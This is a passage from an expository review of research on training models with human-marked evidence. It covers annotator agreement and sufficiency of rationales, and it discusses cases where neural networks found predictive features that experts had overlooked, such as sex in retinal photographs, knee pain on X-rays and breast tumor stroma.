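The study also examined about four million individual predictions. When an explanation was faithful, its plausibility, meaning its agreement with the human marks, was strongly related to whether the answer was right. Answers with the most faithful and most plausible explanations were correct about 90% of the time, and those with faithful but implausible explanations about 12.5% of the time. When the explanation was unfaithful, plausibility made essentially no difference. These results are correlational, but they fit the view that agreement with people only matters if the explanation describes the model. Measuring whether a model is right for the right reasons does not help much in choosing a model, though. Ordinary test accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy under shift, and adding such measures left the correlation at 0.85.

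A second reply concerns the quality of the marks and the tests. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that these models do not receive the image itself but a list of objects that another program has detected in it. That program misses some objects and misnames others. In a dataset called GQA, only 30% of the training questions came with all the visual information needed to answer them. Researchers had also matched human marks to detected objects by position only. By that method an average question had 5.4 relevant objects, but only 2.6 of them had the right content. A model might have been trained to rely on a tree because a cow stood next to it. (Automatic masks can have the same fault. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, show an image of dogs for which a general-purpose segmentation program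 mostly marked the surroundings.)

Reich and Schultz repaired the training inputs by adding missing objects and correcting wrong ones, and tested on questions whose relevant objects the program had detected correctly. In the usual setting, the VisFIS method had raised accuracy under shift from 43.2% to 44.1%. With repaired training and the restricted test, it raised accuracy from 62.5% to 68.8%. Some of that gain depends directly on how accurate the marks are, since sloppier marks, made by matching position only, gave 66.4% with the same repaired inputs, about 2.4 points less. The repair requires a full list of what is in each image, which developers rarely have, and the benefits were inconsistent on a second dataset with looser, everyday questions.

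The tests were also at fault. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), the same two researchers measured how often a model answered correctly without relying on the relevant objects. On GQA's shifted test, one standard model scored 44.6%, and 29.7 of those points came from such answers. This weakens Shrestha and colleagues' result a little, because relevant and random cues can easily do equally well on a test that does not require the relevant evidence. It weakens positive results from the same kind of test at least as much.

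Reich and Schultz therefore made a test that is hard to pass without using the relevant object. For a question such as which animal is in the picture, they replaced the cat in the model's input with a dog and kept the question the same. The standard model's accuracy on these inputs was 16.3%. Training on repaired inputs raised it to 64.4%, while accuracy on the original questions barely changed (40.1% and 41.7%). As with sufficiency in the clothing images, the large change in behavior came from changing the training data.

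### Controls for future claims

Anyone who now claims that human marks made a model use better evidence has to show that other disturbances to training would not have worked as well. This requires comparison runs with irrelevant masks, with random masks and with a penalty that uses no masks, each tuned as carefully as the real method. Shuffling the real masks among the images is probably the fairest random control, since it keeps their sizes and shapes. If a method combines several terms, each needs its own control. VisFIS, for example, passed such a test as a whole, but its invariance term did not.

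The test has to be one that a model can't pass without the evidence in question, and developers must not use it to set the strength of the penalty. Shrestha and colleagues also ask researchers to report training accuracy, arguing that a model that had learned to use the image would not need to get much worse on the training data to do better on the test. To show that the model now relies on different evidence, researchers can remove or replace the relevant part of the input and see whether the answer changes. If they also use heat maps, at least some should come from a method that the training did not optimize.

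*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports that training on human marks can make a text model's attention map, the weights it gives to each word, look more like human reasoning without reducing accuracy. This helps people who want readable maps, but accuracy would also stay the same if only the map had changed and the model still relied on the same words. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) describes a model that marks objects in an image while it reasons about them. Adding a reward for well-placed boxes raised its average accuracy compared with the same training without the reward, while a reward for well-placed points gave no clear gain. The paper's explanation is that a box shows an object's size as well as its location, which helps with questions about distance and overlap. One could test this by rewarding boxes in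 random places and checking whether accuracy still rises.

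## How reliable people are at saying which evidence matters

Most of the methods described so far start from evidence that people marked or approved, and Reich and Schultz found that careless marking reduces the benefit. Researchers can test the marks by checking whether two people mark the same input similarly and whether the marked part is enough to support the label. It also matters whether people know what they base their own judgments on.

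### Agreement between annotators

For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network. Three crowd workers judged whether each post was hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them found it hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that justified that judgment. On average, they highlighted about 5.5 of a post's 23 words.

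Suppose that one worker marks 6 words of a 23-word post, another marks 5, and 4 words are in both sets. Together they have marked 7 different words. Intersection-over-union (IoU), the overlap measure from the X-ray experiments, divides the shared words by that total:

IoU = 4 / 7 = 0.57

Medical researchers often report the Dice coefficient instead, which divides twice the overlap by the sum of the two sizes. Here it is 8/11 = 0.73, so the same marks look better on the Dice scale. Neither number allows for luck. The two workers made the same decision about 20 of the 23 words, or 87%, but two people who scattered 6 and 5 marks at random would agree about 64% of the words on average. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

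kappa = (0.87 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.64

Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. By convention, 0.2 to 0.4 is called fair, 0.4 to 0.6 moderate and 0.6 to 0.8 substantial. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same principle to any number of annotators.

*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.42 for the labels in HateXplain and 0.49 for the words marked as evidence. This is moderate agreement at best, even though the evidence is often a single slur. Some workers were also marking words to justify a label someone else had chosen.

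Reported agreement is higher in other collections. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven text datasets with human rationales and reports kappas between 0.62 and 0.85 for six of them. But for three of the six, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own vote, which inflates the score. If three people each marked a quarter of the words at random, each would still have a kappa of about 0.43 against the majority of the three. Medical doctors marked the seventh dataset, which consists of reports on clinical trials. DeYoung and colleagues did not measure agreement among the doctors but expected it to be high because of their expertise.

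In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) gave people a blurred photograph, a question about it and the answer, and asked them to sharpen only as much of the picture as another person would need to answer the question. The sharpened areas formed a map of what each person judged relevant. A second group answered 78.7% of the questions correctly from the partly sharpened pictures, nearly as many as from the originals (80.0%). When several people made maps for the same question, the average rank correlation between their maps was 0.62, where 1 means that they ranked all parts of the picture in the same order. But a map that highlights the middle of every picture, whatever the question, has a correlation of 0.46 with the human maps, so much of the agreement may come from photographers' habit of putting interesting things in the center.

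Specialists can disagree even when they outline something physical. In *Effects of interobserver and interdisciplinary segmentation variabilities on CT-based radiomics*, three observers from radiology and three from radiation oncology, the field that treats tumors with radiation, outlined the same pancreatic tumors on scans. Measured against a consensus outline, the average Dice score was 0.69 for the radiology group (an IoU of roughly 0.53) and 0.81 for the oncology group. The radiology group also drew tumors about a third smaller, at 36 cubic centimeters compared with 54. A person planning radiation presumably has reason to include doubtful tissue, so the two groups may have been answering slightly different questions.

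Agreement depends heavily on what people are outlining. When four radiotherapy specialists outlined healthy organs, the average Dice score was 0.93 for the liver and 0.34 for a small artery of the heart, according to *The emerging role of radiation therapists in the contouring of organs*. On chest X-rays, radiologists' boxes around the heart and lungs had an IoU of about 0.92 in *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*. For abnormalities, the same project measured overlap only among radiologists who had reported the finding as at least possible, so a radiologist who saw nothing there did not lower the score. An explanation penalty requires people to agree on both whether there is a relevant region and where it ends.

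Two people can mark different evidence and both be right. Das and colleagues point out that if the cat in a picture is enough to answer a question, any larger region containing the cat is enough too. Annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic online comments, gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and counted as matches any answers they accepted as equally correct, the figure was at least 72% for every question.

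The words people mark also depend on their instructions. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) compares two projects on the sentiment of reviews. One asked people to mark the most important words that would tell someone to see the film, and the other asked them to mark all words that reflect the sentiment. A model penalized for using unmarked words would have to ignore far more of the text under the first instruction.

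### Whether the marked part is enough

If people mark the right words, a model should be able to answer from those words alone. The usual test is called sufficiency:

sufficiency = p(label | full input) − p(label | marked part)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the label. If a model gives the label "positive" a probability of 90% from the whole review and 85% from only the marked words, the score is 0.05 and the marked words contain nearly everything the model needs. If the probability from the marked words is only 30%, the score is 0.60. A negative score means that the rest of the text lowered the label's probability. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) shows a film review for which a model was more confident given only the words "the greatest family-oriented" than given the whole sentence.

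*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied the test to six datasets, with the scale reversed so that a high score is good. A low score does not by itself show whether the annotator's marks or the model is to blame. In one example, the annotator was supporting the claim that an album came out in 1997. The score was 0.005 out of 1 because the annotator marked the sentence with the release date but not the album's title. In another example, one sentence described a man sitting on a couch and the other a man lying down. The annotator marked exactly the two words that conflict, but the score was 0.002 because the model had not learned that they conflict.

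In five of the six datasets, the text people marked as evidence was less sufficient on its own for RoBERTa, the most accurate model in the study, than for the much simpler logistic regression or random forests. Stronger models may use more of the text, or they may handle clipped sentences poorly because these are unlike their training data.

Carton and colleagues also tested the reverse, removing the marked words and keeping the rest. RoBERTa's confidence fell by only 0.3 to 0.5 on average, so it could often still get the answer from unmarked words. Some of that remaining evidence is surely spurious, but some is legitimate. One comment contained two personal attacks, of which an annotator had marked only one, and removing that one barely changed the model's confidence. A rule against using unmarked words would have prevented the model from using the second attack.

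The score measures confidence, but accuracy matters in practice. Carton and colleagues concluded in 2020 that, by this standard, human marks were good for checking facts, reading comprehension and long film reviews, mixed for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and poor for short film reviews and personal attacks. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) then tested whether a model can learn from the marks. The first two columns of results below are for one model, trained on full texts and tested on either the full text or only the marked words. The other two are for models that learned to pick out the marked words.

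| Dataset | Full text | Marked words only | Trained to imitate the marks | Best modified version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 68.1% | 73.9% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 90.2% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| E-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 89.7% | 73.9% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

People's evidence marks raised the model's accuracy by almost six points on MultiRC, because they helped it ignore distracting sentences, but lowered it by almost sixteen on E-SNLI. When Carton and colleagues also trained the model on marked words, its accuracy on E-SNLI rose to nearly 100%, but they suspect that the marks revealed the label. Annotators had to mark words in both sentences for a contradiction, but were allowed to mark words only in the second for a pair with no clear relation. A model could therefore learn to infer the label from the position of the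 marks.

Training a model to imitate the human marks helped little or not at all, even on MultiRC. Carton and colleagues found one reason by deliberately corrupting the marks. On MultiRC, human marks stopped helping once about 40% of the marked words were missing, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. The researchers therefore tried versions that penalized missed words more heavily, and versions that tagged the marked words as important but left the rest of the text visible. The best version on each dataset used the tags, so the model could depart from the human marks. On E-SNLI, however, tagging lowered accuracy on average across all the versions tried, and the final gain was not statistically significant.

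An earlier result is less favorable to human marks than it looks. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) reports 90.0% accuracy on film reviews for a network trained with human marks and 88.5% for a similar one trained without them, a difference of three reviews in a test set of 200. Judges preferred the first network's explanations by 43% to 20%, with the rest undecided, but they saw only reviews that both networks had classified correctly. Where both were wrong, the network trained with human marks tended to pick passages that supported its mistake, while the other more often picked passages that pointed to the right answer.

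Kamp and colleagues trained four language models on human marks, using 14 versions of six tasks. Average accuracy, measured by the F1 score, rose on 6 to 8 of the 14 versions, depending on the model. Across repeated training runs, 83% of BERT's improvements were consistent, and none of GPT-Neo's were. BERT's largest consistent gain in F1 was 14%, in recognizing arguments about topics absent from its training data, compared with 1% on familiar topics. Marks ought to help with unfamiliar topics because they steer a model away from the vocabulary of particular topics.

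Kamp and colleagues also expected marks with good sufficiency scores to be the most useful for training, but found no such relationship. In the most extreme cases, models were usually more accurate on inputs where the marks alone were not enough. They now read the score as a measure of how much the surrounding words affect the model. A developer therefore cannot use it to decide in advance whether a set of human marks is worth training on.

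### Whether people know what drives their judgments

When annotators highlight a word, they are reporting on their own judgment, and the report can be wrong even when the judgment is right. Tan notes that most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain why. People also give explanations for incorrect labels, and those explanations don't reveal the error.

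The classic evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explaining their choices often rely on common theories about what causes such choices instead of observing their own thinking, so an outsider who hears the situation described gives much the same reasons. On this view, the evidence people mark as relevant would largely be what people in general consider plausible.

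A mistaken report can also hide an illegitimate reason. Tan cites research on admission decisions in which people justified race-based preferences by pointing to legitimate information about the applicants. A mask built from those explanations would mark the legitimate information as relevant and would not show that race had influenced the decisions.

Other studies measure this gap numerically. Researchers ask a judge to rate many cases described by the same few cues, such as stocks with their earnings, dividends and recent prices. They use regression to estimate how much each cue affects the ratings, then compare these weights with the ones the judge reports, for example by dividing 100 points among the cues. In a 1971 review of such studies, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported that judges commonly overestimated how much they relied on minor cues and underestimated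 how much they relied on the few cues that accounted for most of their ratings.

People may have more insight than these numbers suggest. In 1989 Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty showed people a set of statistically derived weightings that included their own, and many could pick theirs out. Part of the problem may therefore be the difficulty of turning a feel for the cues into numbers. Highlighting words avoids that difficulty, but a person who lists too many cues will also mark words that had little to do with the verdict.

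How much people's reliability matters depends on where the label comes from. Tan separates tasks in which a model should reproduce human judgments from tasks in which the label comes from the world, such as whether a treatment worked. Whether a post is offensive depends largely on how people take it, so their reasons are also reasons for the label, even if they report them badly. But a patient's death does not depend on what a doctor finds relevant. When a doctor marks part of a medical record as relevant, the mark is a hypothesis about the disease, and it could be wrong even if we knew exactly how the doctor reasoned.

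### Naming predictors and combining them

The strongest case for using human knowledge in prediction comes from research in which people predicted less accurately than simple formulas. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares experts with formulas that add up scores on several predictors. In one dataset, judges predicted the grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten predictors, including test scores and earlier grades. The judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. A formula that gave all ten predictors equal weight reached 0.60. Weights fitted to the data reached 0.57 when tested on new data, and even random weights averaged 0.51, as long as each had the right sign.

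Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing predictors and at knowing whether each one raises or lowers the outcome, but bad at combining them. This supports having experts name candidate predictors and their directions, then using arithmetic or data to combine them. His conclusion also fits the pneumonia model, where doctors knew that asthma was dangerous but not how dangerous.

The finding does not support limiting a model to the predictors that experts name. These comparisons included only predictors that somebody had already thought worth recording, so they show that named predictors tend to be useful, but not how many useful ones went unnamed. Someone could name ten predictors, all of them good, and still miss the best one. Equal weights work so well because the predictors overlap, as test scores and grades do, so getting a weight wrong, or even dropping one predictor, changes little.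 But if an unnamed predictor carries information that the others lack, they cannot make up for leaving it out.

Vetoing a predictor sets its weight to zero, so a veto is also a judgment about weight, and Dawes found that people handle weights badly. This is less of a worry when the person has an independent reason for the veto, but a mask of relevant words includes no such reason for the words it leaves out.

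### Experts, several annotators and language models

Expertise helps less than DeYoung and colleagues expected it to with their doctors. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) asked two specialists in human-rights law to predict the outcome of 40 cases at the European Court of Human Rights and mark the facts that supported each prediction. Across 76 case-article pairs, the experts' agreement on what to mark had an average kappa of 0.24 and a highest kappa of 0.56. One expert marked 485 words on average and the other 373. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to missing context. For example, the experts did not know which complaint was the main one or which part of a long article was at issue. Clearer questions might therefore improve agreement more than better-qualified annotators would. Muscato and colleagues report that two experts on a simpler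 task, marking words in offensive comments about Brazilian politicians, reached an alpha of 0.62.

Experts can still recognize bad reasons. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) showed a lawyer passages from ten cases in which the same court had found a violation. Two automatic methods for extracting rationales from a trained model had selected some of the passages, and another lawyer had chosen the rest. The first lawyer judged that one method's passages neither supported the finding nor were sufficient for it in nine of the ten cases, and that the other method's failed in the same way in seven. Many were fragments such as a date and half a clause. The human selections were much more sufficient, but the lawyer who made them already knew the outcome, which makes it easier to find facts that fit.

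Careful review also finds errors in crowd work. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two specialists reread the 597 HateXplain test posts where a model's prediction differed from the crowd's label. They considered 335 of the labels problematic, about 17% of the whole test set. The true share could be higher, because they did not check the posts where the two matched.

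Training annotators raises agreement. The native speakers who marked hate speech in Hindi, Telugu and English for *X-MuTeST* (2026) began with 61–80% agreement, which rose after more guidance sessions and a second round of marking. This shows that they learned to apply the same rule, but that rule may still overlook relevant evidence.

Using several annotators helps with omissions if the developers keep every word that anyone marked. Majority voting discards words that only one person noticed. For HateXplain, Kamp and colleagues compared the words that any annotator had marked with the words that all of them had marked. The larger set had better sufficiency scores for all four models and mostly led to better results in training, which fits the finding that missing words do more damage than extra ones.

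Muscato and colleagues trained models on the proportion of annotators who chose each label and each word. On HateXplain, one such model predicted the split in annotators' votes better than its counterpart trained on majority votes (a soft accuracy of 70.2% against 64.4%), but was slightly worse at predicting the majority label (68.7% against 69.6%). On the Portuguese comments, a model trained on randomly chosen words and one trained on the experts' words were both 90.4% accurate, much as random masks had matched human ones for visual questions. Muscato and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences are weak evidence.

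Language models can now do the marking at far lower cost, but there is little evidence yet that this improves the marks. For *Learning to Explain* (2026), a language model marked the words and two people checked a sample. Their agreement was high for sentiment (alpha 0.84 on 195 examples) and lower for grammar (0.64 on 51). Namazov and colleagues asked three open models to judge the legal passages as their second lawyer had. The highest kappa was 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71, and the lowest was below zero. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the result is a poor guide to current ones. Even with a better model or a better annotator, developers who grade the marks by how well they match human marks will count any valid evidence that people missed as a mistake.

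High agreement between people who correct a machine's draft is also hard to interpret. In radiotherapy, for example, software often draws the first outline of an organ and specialists correct it. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, a systematic review, finds that specialists' outlines vary less when they start from the software's draft, most consistently for organs with clear edges, such as the lungs and bladder. Some of the added agreement may come from better outlines, but people who edit the same draft will also agree wherever they leave it unchanged, including where it is wrong. Comparing their corrected marks with those of annotators who never saw the draft would separate real improvement from agreement caused by the shared draft.

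## Valid features that people had overlooked

Annotators can agree perfectly and still all miss the same evidence, so comparing their marks will not reveal the omission. People discover it only when someone predicts the label from evidence that no expert would have marked. This happened with the retina, the example Selbst and Barocas mention.

### Sex in photographs of the retina

Eye specialists photograph the back of the eye to look for damage to the retina, the layer that senses light. The picture shows blood vessels spreading out from the optic disc, a pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the macula, a darker area whose center, the fovea, gives the sharpest vision. Specialists have studied this view since the mid-1800s, but they aren't taught how to tell a man's retina from a woman's.

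In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on 1.78 million retinal photographs from 284,335 patients to predict the risk factors that doctors enter into heart-risk calculators, including sex. They tested the networks on 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, an American service that screens people for diabetic eye disease.

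The model predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 on both test sets, so given one man's photograph and one woman's, it would pick out the man about 97 times in 100. Another network's age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the average age. A further network predicted heart attacks and other major cardiovascular events from the photographs alone about as well as a European risk calculator (AUC 0.70 against 0.72), though the test data contained only 150 such events.

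Poplin and colleagues also showed ophthalmologists heat maps for 100 photographs without telling them what the model was predicting. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc. But the researchers made these maps with smaller, less accurate networks trained for the purpose, so the maps are only indirect evidence about the network that scored 0.97.

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, showed that doctors can build a similar model without writing code. They gave 173,819 UK Biobank photographs to an automated Google service, which designed and trained the network. On later photographs from the same study, the AUC was 0.93 and the accuracy 86.5%. (In one photograph, the person's recorded sex differed from their genetic sex. The model's answer matched the genetic sex and counted as an error.)

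On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, taken with a different camera, accuracy fell to 78.6%. Of these, 108 showed damage at or near the fovea. The model classified 69.4% of those 108 correctly and 85.4% of the other 144, so nearly all of the drop came from the photographs with this damage. Korot and colleagues infer that the network relies partly on the fovea. The disease may also have caused errors in other ways, since the model was trained on UK Biobank's volunteers, who are mostly healthy.

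The signal also appears in other populations. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans of the retina in a mixed group of clinic patients. In *The German National Cohort* (2026), Roa, Beuse and colleagues trained seven standard networks on photographs from a health study of the general population in Germany. The best had an AUC of 0.92 and an accuracy of 84%.

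### Measurements that specialists already had

Once it was clear that retinal photographs contain information about a person's sex, ophthalmologists looked for it with their own tools. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, photographed the right eyes of 76 healthy men and 36 healthy women, whose average age was 26. They took 39 measurements from each picture, including the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the amounts of red, green and blue at eight spots around it. Of these, 25 differed between the sexes at the usual 5% significance level, where chance alone would produce about two. Neighboring spots have similar colors, so these are not 25 separate findings. The men's retinas looked redder. Yamashita and colleagues attribute this to the layer behind the retina, which is thinner in men and lets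 its large blood vessels show through.

A regression on seven of the measurements scored 77.9%. The abstract and several later papers call this an accuracy rate, but the results section reports it as an AUC, as does *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a later paper from the same group. An accuracy of 77.9% would be unimpressive, because answering "man" for all 112 people would have been right 67.9% of the time. Answering that way would give an AUC of 0.5, which is chance. The known measurements were well above that at 0.78 but far below the network's 0.97. The group later obtained 80.4% with another regression and concluded, in *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, that the known measurements are still insufficient.

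Researchers had measured vessel angles and retinal color for years for other purposes. Combining them to tell men from women did not require machine learning, but apparently nobody had done it until a network had.

In a letter about the paper, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) report that their own network identified sex from UK Biobank retinal photographs with 82.9% accuracy. They used it to test other explanations. One was that the network detects a patchy pattern in women's retinas, which might arise because each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes at random. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so cannot have this pattern. If the network had relied on the pattern, it should have classified them as male, but it classified 33 of 36 as female. Dieck and colleagues also marked the fovea and the optic disc by hand in 15,000 photographs and found that their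 sizes and positions did not distinguish the sexes.

Dieck and colleagues had more success covering parts of each picture and watching how the network's answer changed. The area around the optic disc mattered a great deal in about 80% of 120 photographs, which led them to the angles between the vessels there. They then built an online quiz that taught people to use these angles. About 200 people took it and classified an average of 54% of the test photographs correctly. The best scored around 70%, and ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else. Dieck and colleagues concluded that the network was also using features that nobody had identified yet.

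### From the network to the specialists

The University of British Columbia study *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) used a more careful way to learn from a network. The researchers treated the network's explanations only as a source of guesses, which they then tested on photographs the network had never seen.

They trained their network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes, far fewer than the 1.78 million that Poplin and colleagues had. Its AUC was 0.66 on test photographs from one source and 0.73 on those from another. They then studied its heat maps, along with photographs that a program had altered until the network rated them as more male or more female. The more male versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. They based 14 hypotheses on these observations, each about something they could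 measure, such as the total length of the vessels.

In 100 new photographs, nine of the predicted differences were statistically significant. The researchers tested these nine again on 400 more photographs, this time correcting for the number of tests, and five remained significant. Men had more branches and branching points in their retinal vessels, a greater total vessel length, more vessel area in the upper quadrant on the temple side, and a darker ring around the optic disc.

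The differences between men and women were much smaller in the second test. Men had more branching points than women by 0.98 standard deviations in the first test, which would be a large effect, but by only 0.30 in the second. The difference in vessel area over the whole retina fell from 0.59 to 0.01. If the researchers had stopped after the first test, they would have reported several differences that don't exist and exaggerated the rest.

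Even the five confirmed features are weak. Men's retinas had more branching points by 0.30 standard deviations, so choosing the retina with more of them would identify the man in about 58% of pairs of one man and one woman. The reported p-values also match one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests on the same figures would have confirmed only three of the five, excluding total vessel length and vessel area. In an earlier version of the paper, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), men still had a darker ring after the researchers removed eyes with mild irregularities around the optic disc, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

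Delavari and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the features. They showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of photographs, each with one man's retina and one woman's, and asked them to pick the man's. The ophthalmologists chose correctly 51.6% of the time, not significantly different from guessing. A group of 31 people who had never worked with retinal photographs scored 52.0%. Everyone then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation on the new features and 50 practice pairs with feedback. On another 100 pairs without feedback, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the others 66.2%.

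A network's AUC is the share of random man-woman pairs in which it would pick the man, so these scores can be compared directly with the networks'. After training, people did about as well as the study's own small network, but Poplin and colleagues' network would be right about 97% of the time. Choosing between two photographs is also easier than judging one at a time, as the online quiz required. Under standard assumptions, 66% on pairs corresponds to roughly 61% on single photographs, still better than the quiz takers' 54%.

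The study had no third group that practiced without the presentation, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with feedback rather than from the named features. Still, years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to research on sorting day-old chicks by sex. That skill was thought to take long experience, but novices matched the professionals after researchers explained one distinguishing feature to them, so the hard part had been finding the feature.

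The group's follow-up, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), studied eyes damaged by diabetes. It used 2,967 photographs of men and women matched for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. Two networks predicted sex with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The heat maps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and large vessels in men. The researchers hypothesize that women may be more prone to swelling of the macula and men to the advanced form of the disease, in which new vessels grow. In their earlier work, tests on new photographs eliminated 9 of 14 hypotheses. They did not repeat those tests here, so this hypothesis is at about the stage where those 14 began.

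After almost a decade, researchers are far surer that retinal photographs contain a signal of sex than they are of what it consists of, and other recent work has complicated the explanation. Roa and colleagues found slightly denser vessels in women, while the Canadian study found more vessels in men. The two measured different things, and Roa and colleagues could not correct for the length of the eye, which affects how large the vessels look in a photograph. Men's eyes are longer on average, by 0.86 millimeters in Yamashita and colleagues' sample. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* (2026) did adjust for eye length, and found thinner retinas in women but no difference in how densely blood vessels fill the macula. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) combines the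 known measurements into a score from 0 to 1 for how male or female a retina looks, and uses it on 1,653 healthy eyes to look for links with smoking and disease.

### What a mask from 2017 would have forbidden

A neural network can predict a person's sex from a retinal photograph with an AUC of 0.97. If a developer had asked eye specialists in 2017 to mark the parts of the photograph relevant to sex, they would have had nothing to mark. A method that penalizes a model for using anything outside the marked area would then have penalized it for using any part of the photograph, and a network that used none of it could only have guessed, with an AUC of 0.5.

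With the penalty that Ross and colleagues developed, the result would have depended on how the specialists understood the request. If they marked only what they knew to be misleading, such as a label printed by the camera, the signal would have survived. If they marked everything they believed had no bearing on sex, they would have marked the whole photograph, because they would have treated a lack of evidence that a feature was relevant as evidence that it was irrelevant.

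A mask drawn today would be better but probably still too strict. Someone who knew the Canadian results might mark the vessels and the ring around the optic disc as relevant. The network could still use patterns in those places that nobody has named, because a mask restricts only location. But it would lose the fovea, which Korot and colleagues' results suggest is important.

Patients would have lost nothing if the model couldn't predict sex, since their records already contain it. Those records also make this a clear example, because the label is almost always right and doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the photograph. In other cases, the overlooked evidence is relevant to treatment or to a person's freedom.

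### Knee pain, breast tumors and judges

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which dates from the 1950s. The grade depends mainly on bone spurs and how far the gap between the bones has narrowed. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. One common explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress. In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues tested this explanation in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*. They used X-rays from 4,172 people in a long-running American arthritis study. They trained a network to predict the pain that patients reported instead of the grade that radiologists gave, and tested it on 1,295 people whose X-rays had not been used in training.

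The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. If the gap were 10 points on a pain scale, it would be 9.1 points between patients with the same grade and 5.7 between patients with the same prediction. The results were similar for patients with low incomes and those with less education. Pierson and colleagues conclude that much of the unexplained pain comes from something in the knee that the grading scale leaves out. This omission can affect treatment, because the severity of arthritis influences who is offered a new knee. However, networks can recognize a patient's race from an X-ray, and a network that simply assigned more pain to Black patients would also shrink the gap. The 43% may therefore overstate how much of the gap the joint itself explains.

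Even without a mask, a network trained to predict the radiologists' grades would have learned to ignore the other signs of pain, because they did not help predict them. Experts can limit a model's evidence through the labels they supply as well as the features they mark.

Pathologists grade breast cancer by checking under a microscope whether the cancer cells form tubes, how abnormal their nuclei look and how many are dividing, a method that has changed little since the 1920s. In their 2011 paper *Systematic analysis of breast cancer morphology uncovers stromal features associated with survival*, Andrew Beck and colleagues had a computer measure 6,642 features of each sample, including features of the stroma, the connective tissue around the cancer cells. They built a model of survival from 248 Dutch patients and tested it on 328 patients in Vancouver. The model's score was strongly associated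 with survival in both groups, even after they adjusted for the standard clinical and molecular measures. Three features of the stroma were more strongly associated with survival than the features of the cancer cells in the model.

There were 27 times as many measurements as patients, so some were bound to fit the Dutch data by accident. At the 5% level, about 330 of the 6,642 measurements would look significant even if none of them mattered, so the result depends heavily on the Vancouver patients. People marked examples of cancer tissue and stroma so that the computer could learn to tell them apart, but they did not decide which of the two mattered. Pathologists marking the relevant part of each slide according to their grading system would have marked the cancer cells and excluded the stroma.

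The third case concerns how judges in the United States decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan trained a network to predict these decisions from police photographs in a North Carolina county. The photograph alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in who went to jail. Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of the network's predictions about 20 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The jailing rates for people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes differed by about 5 points.

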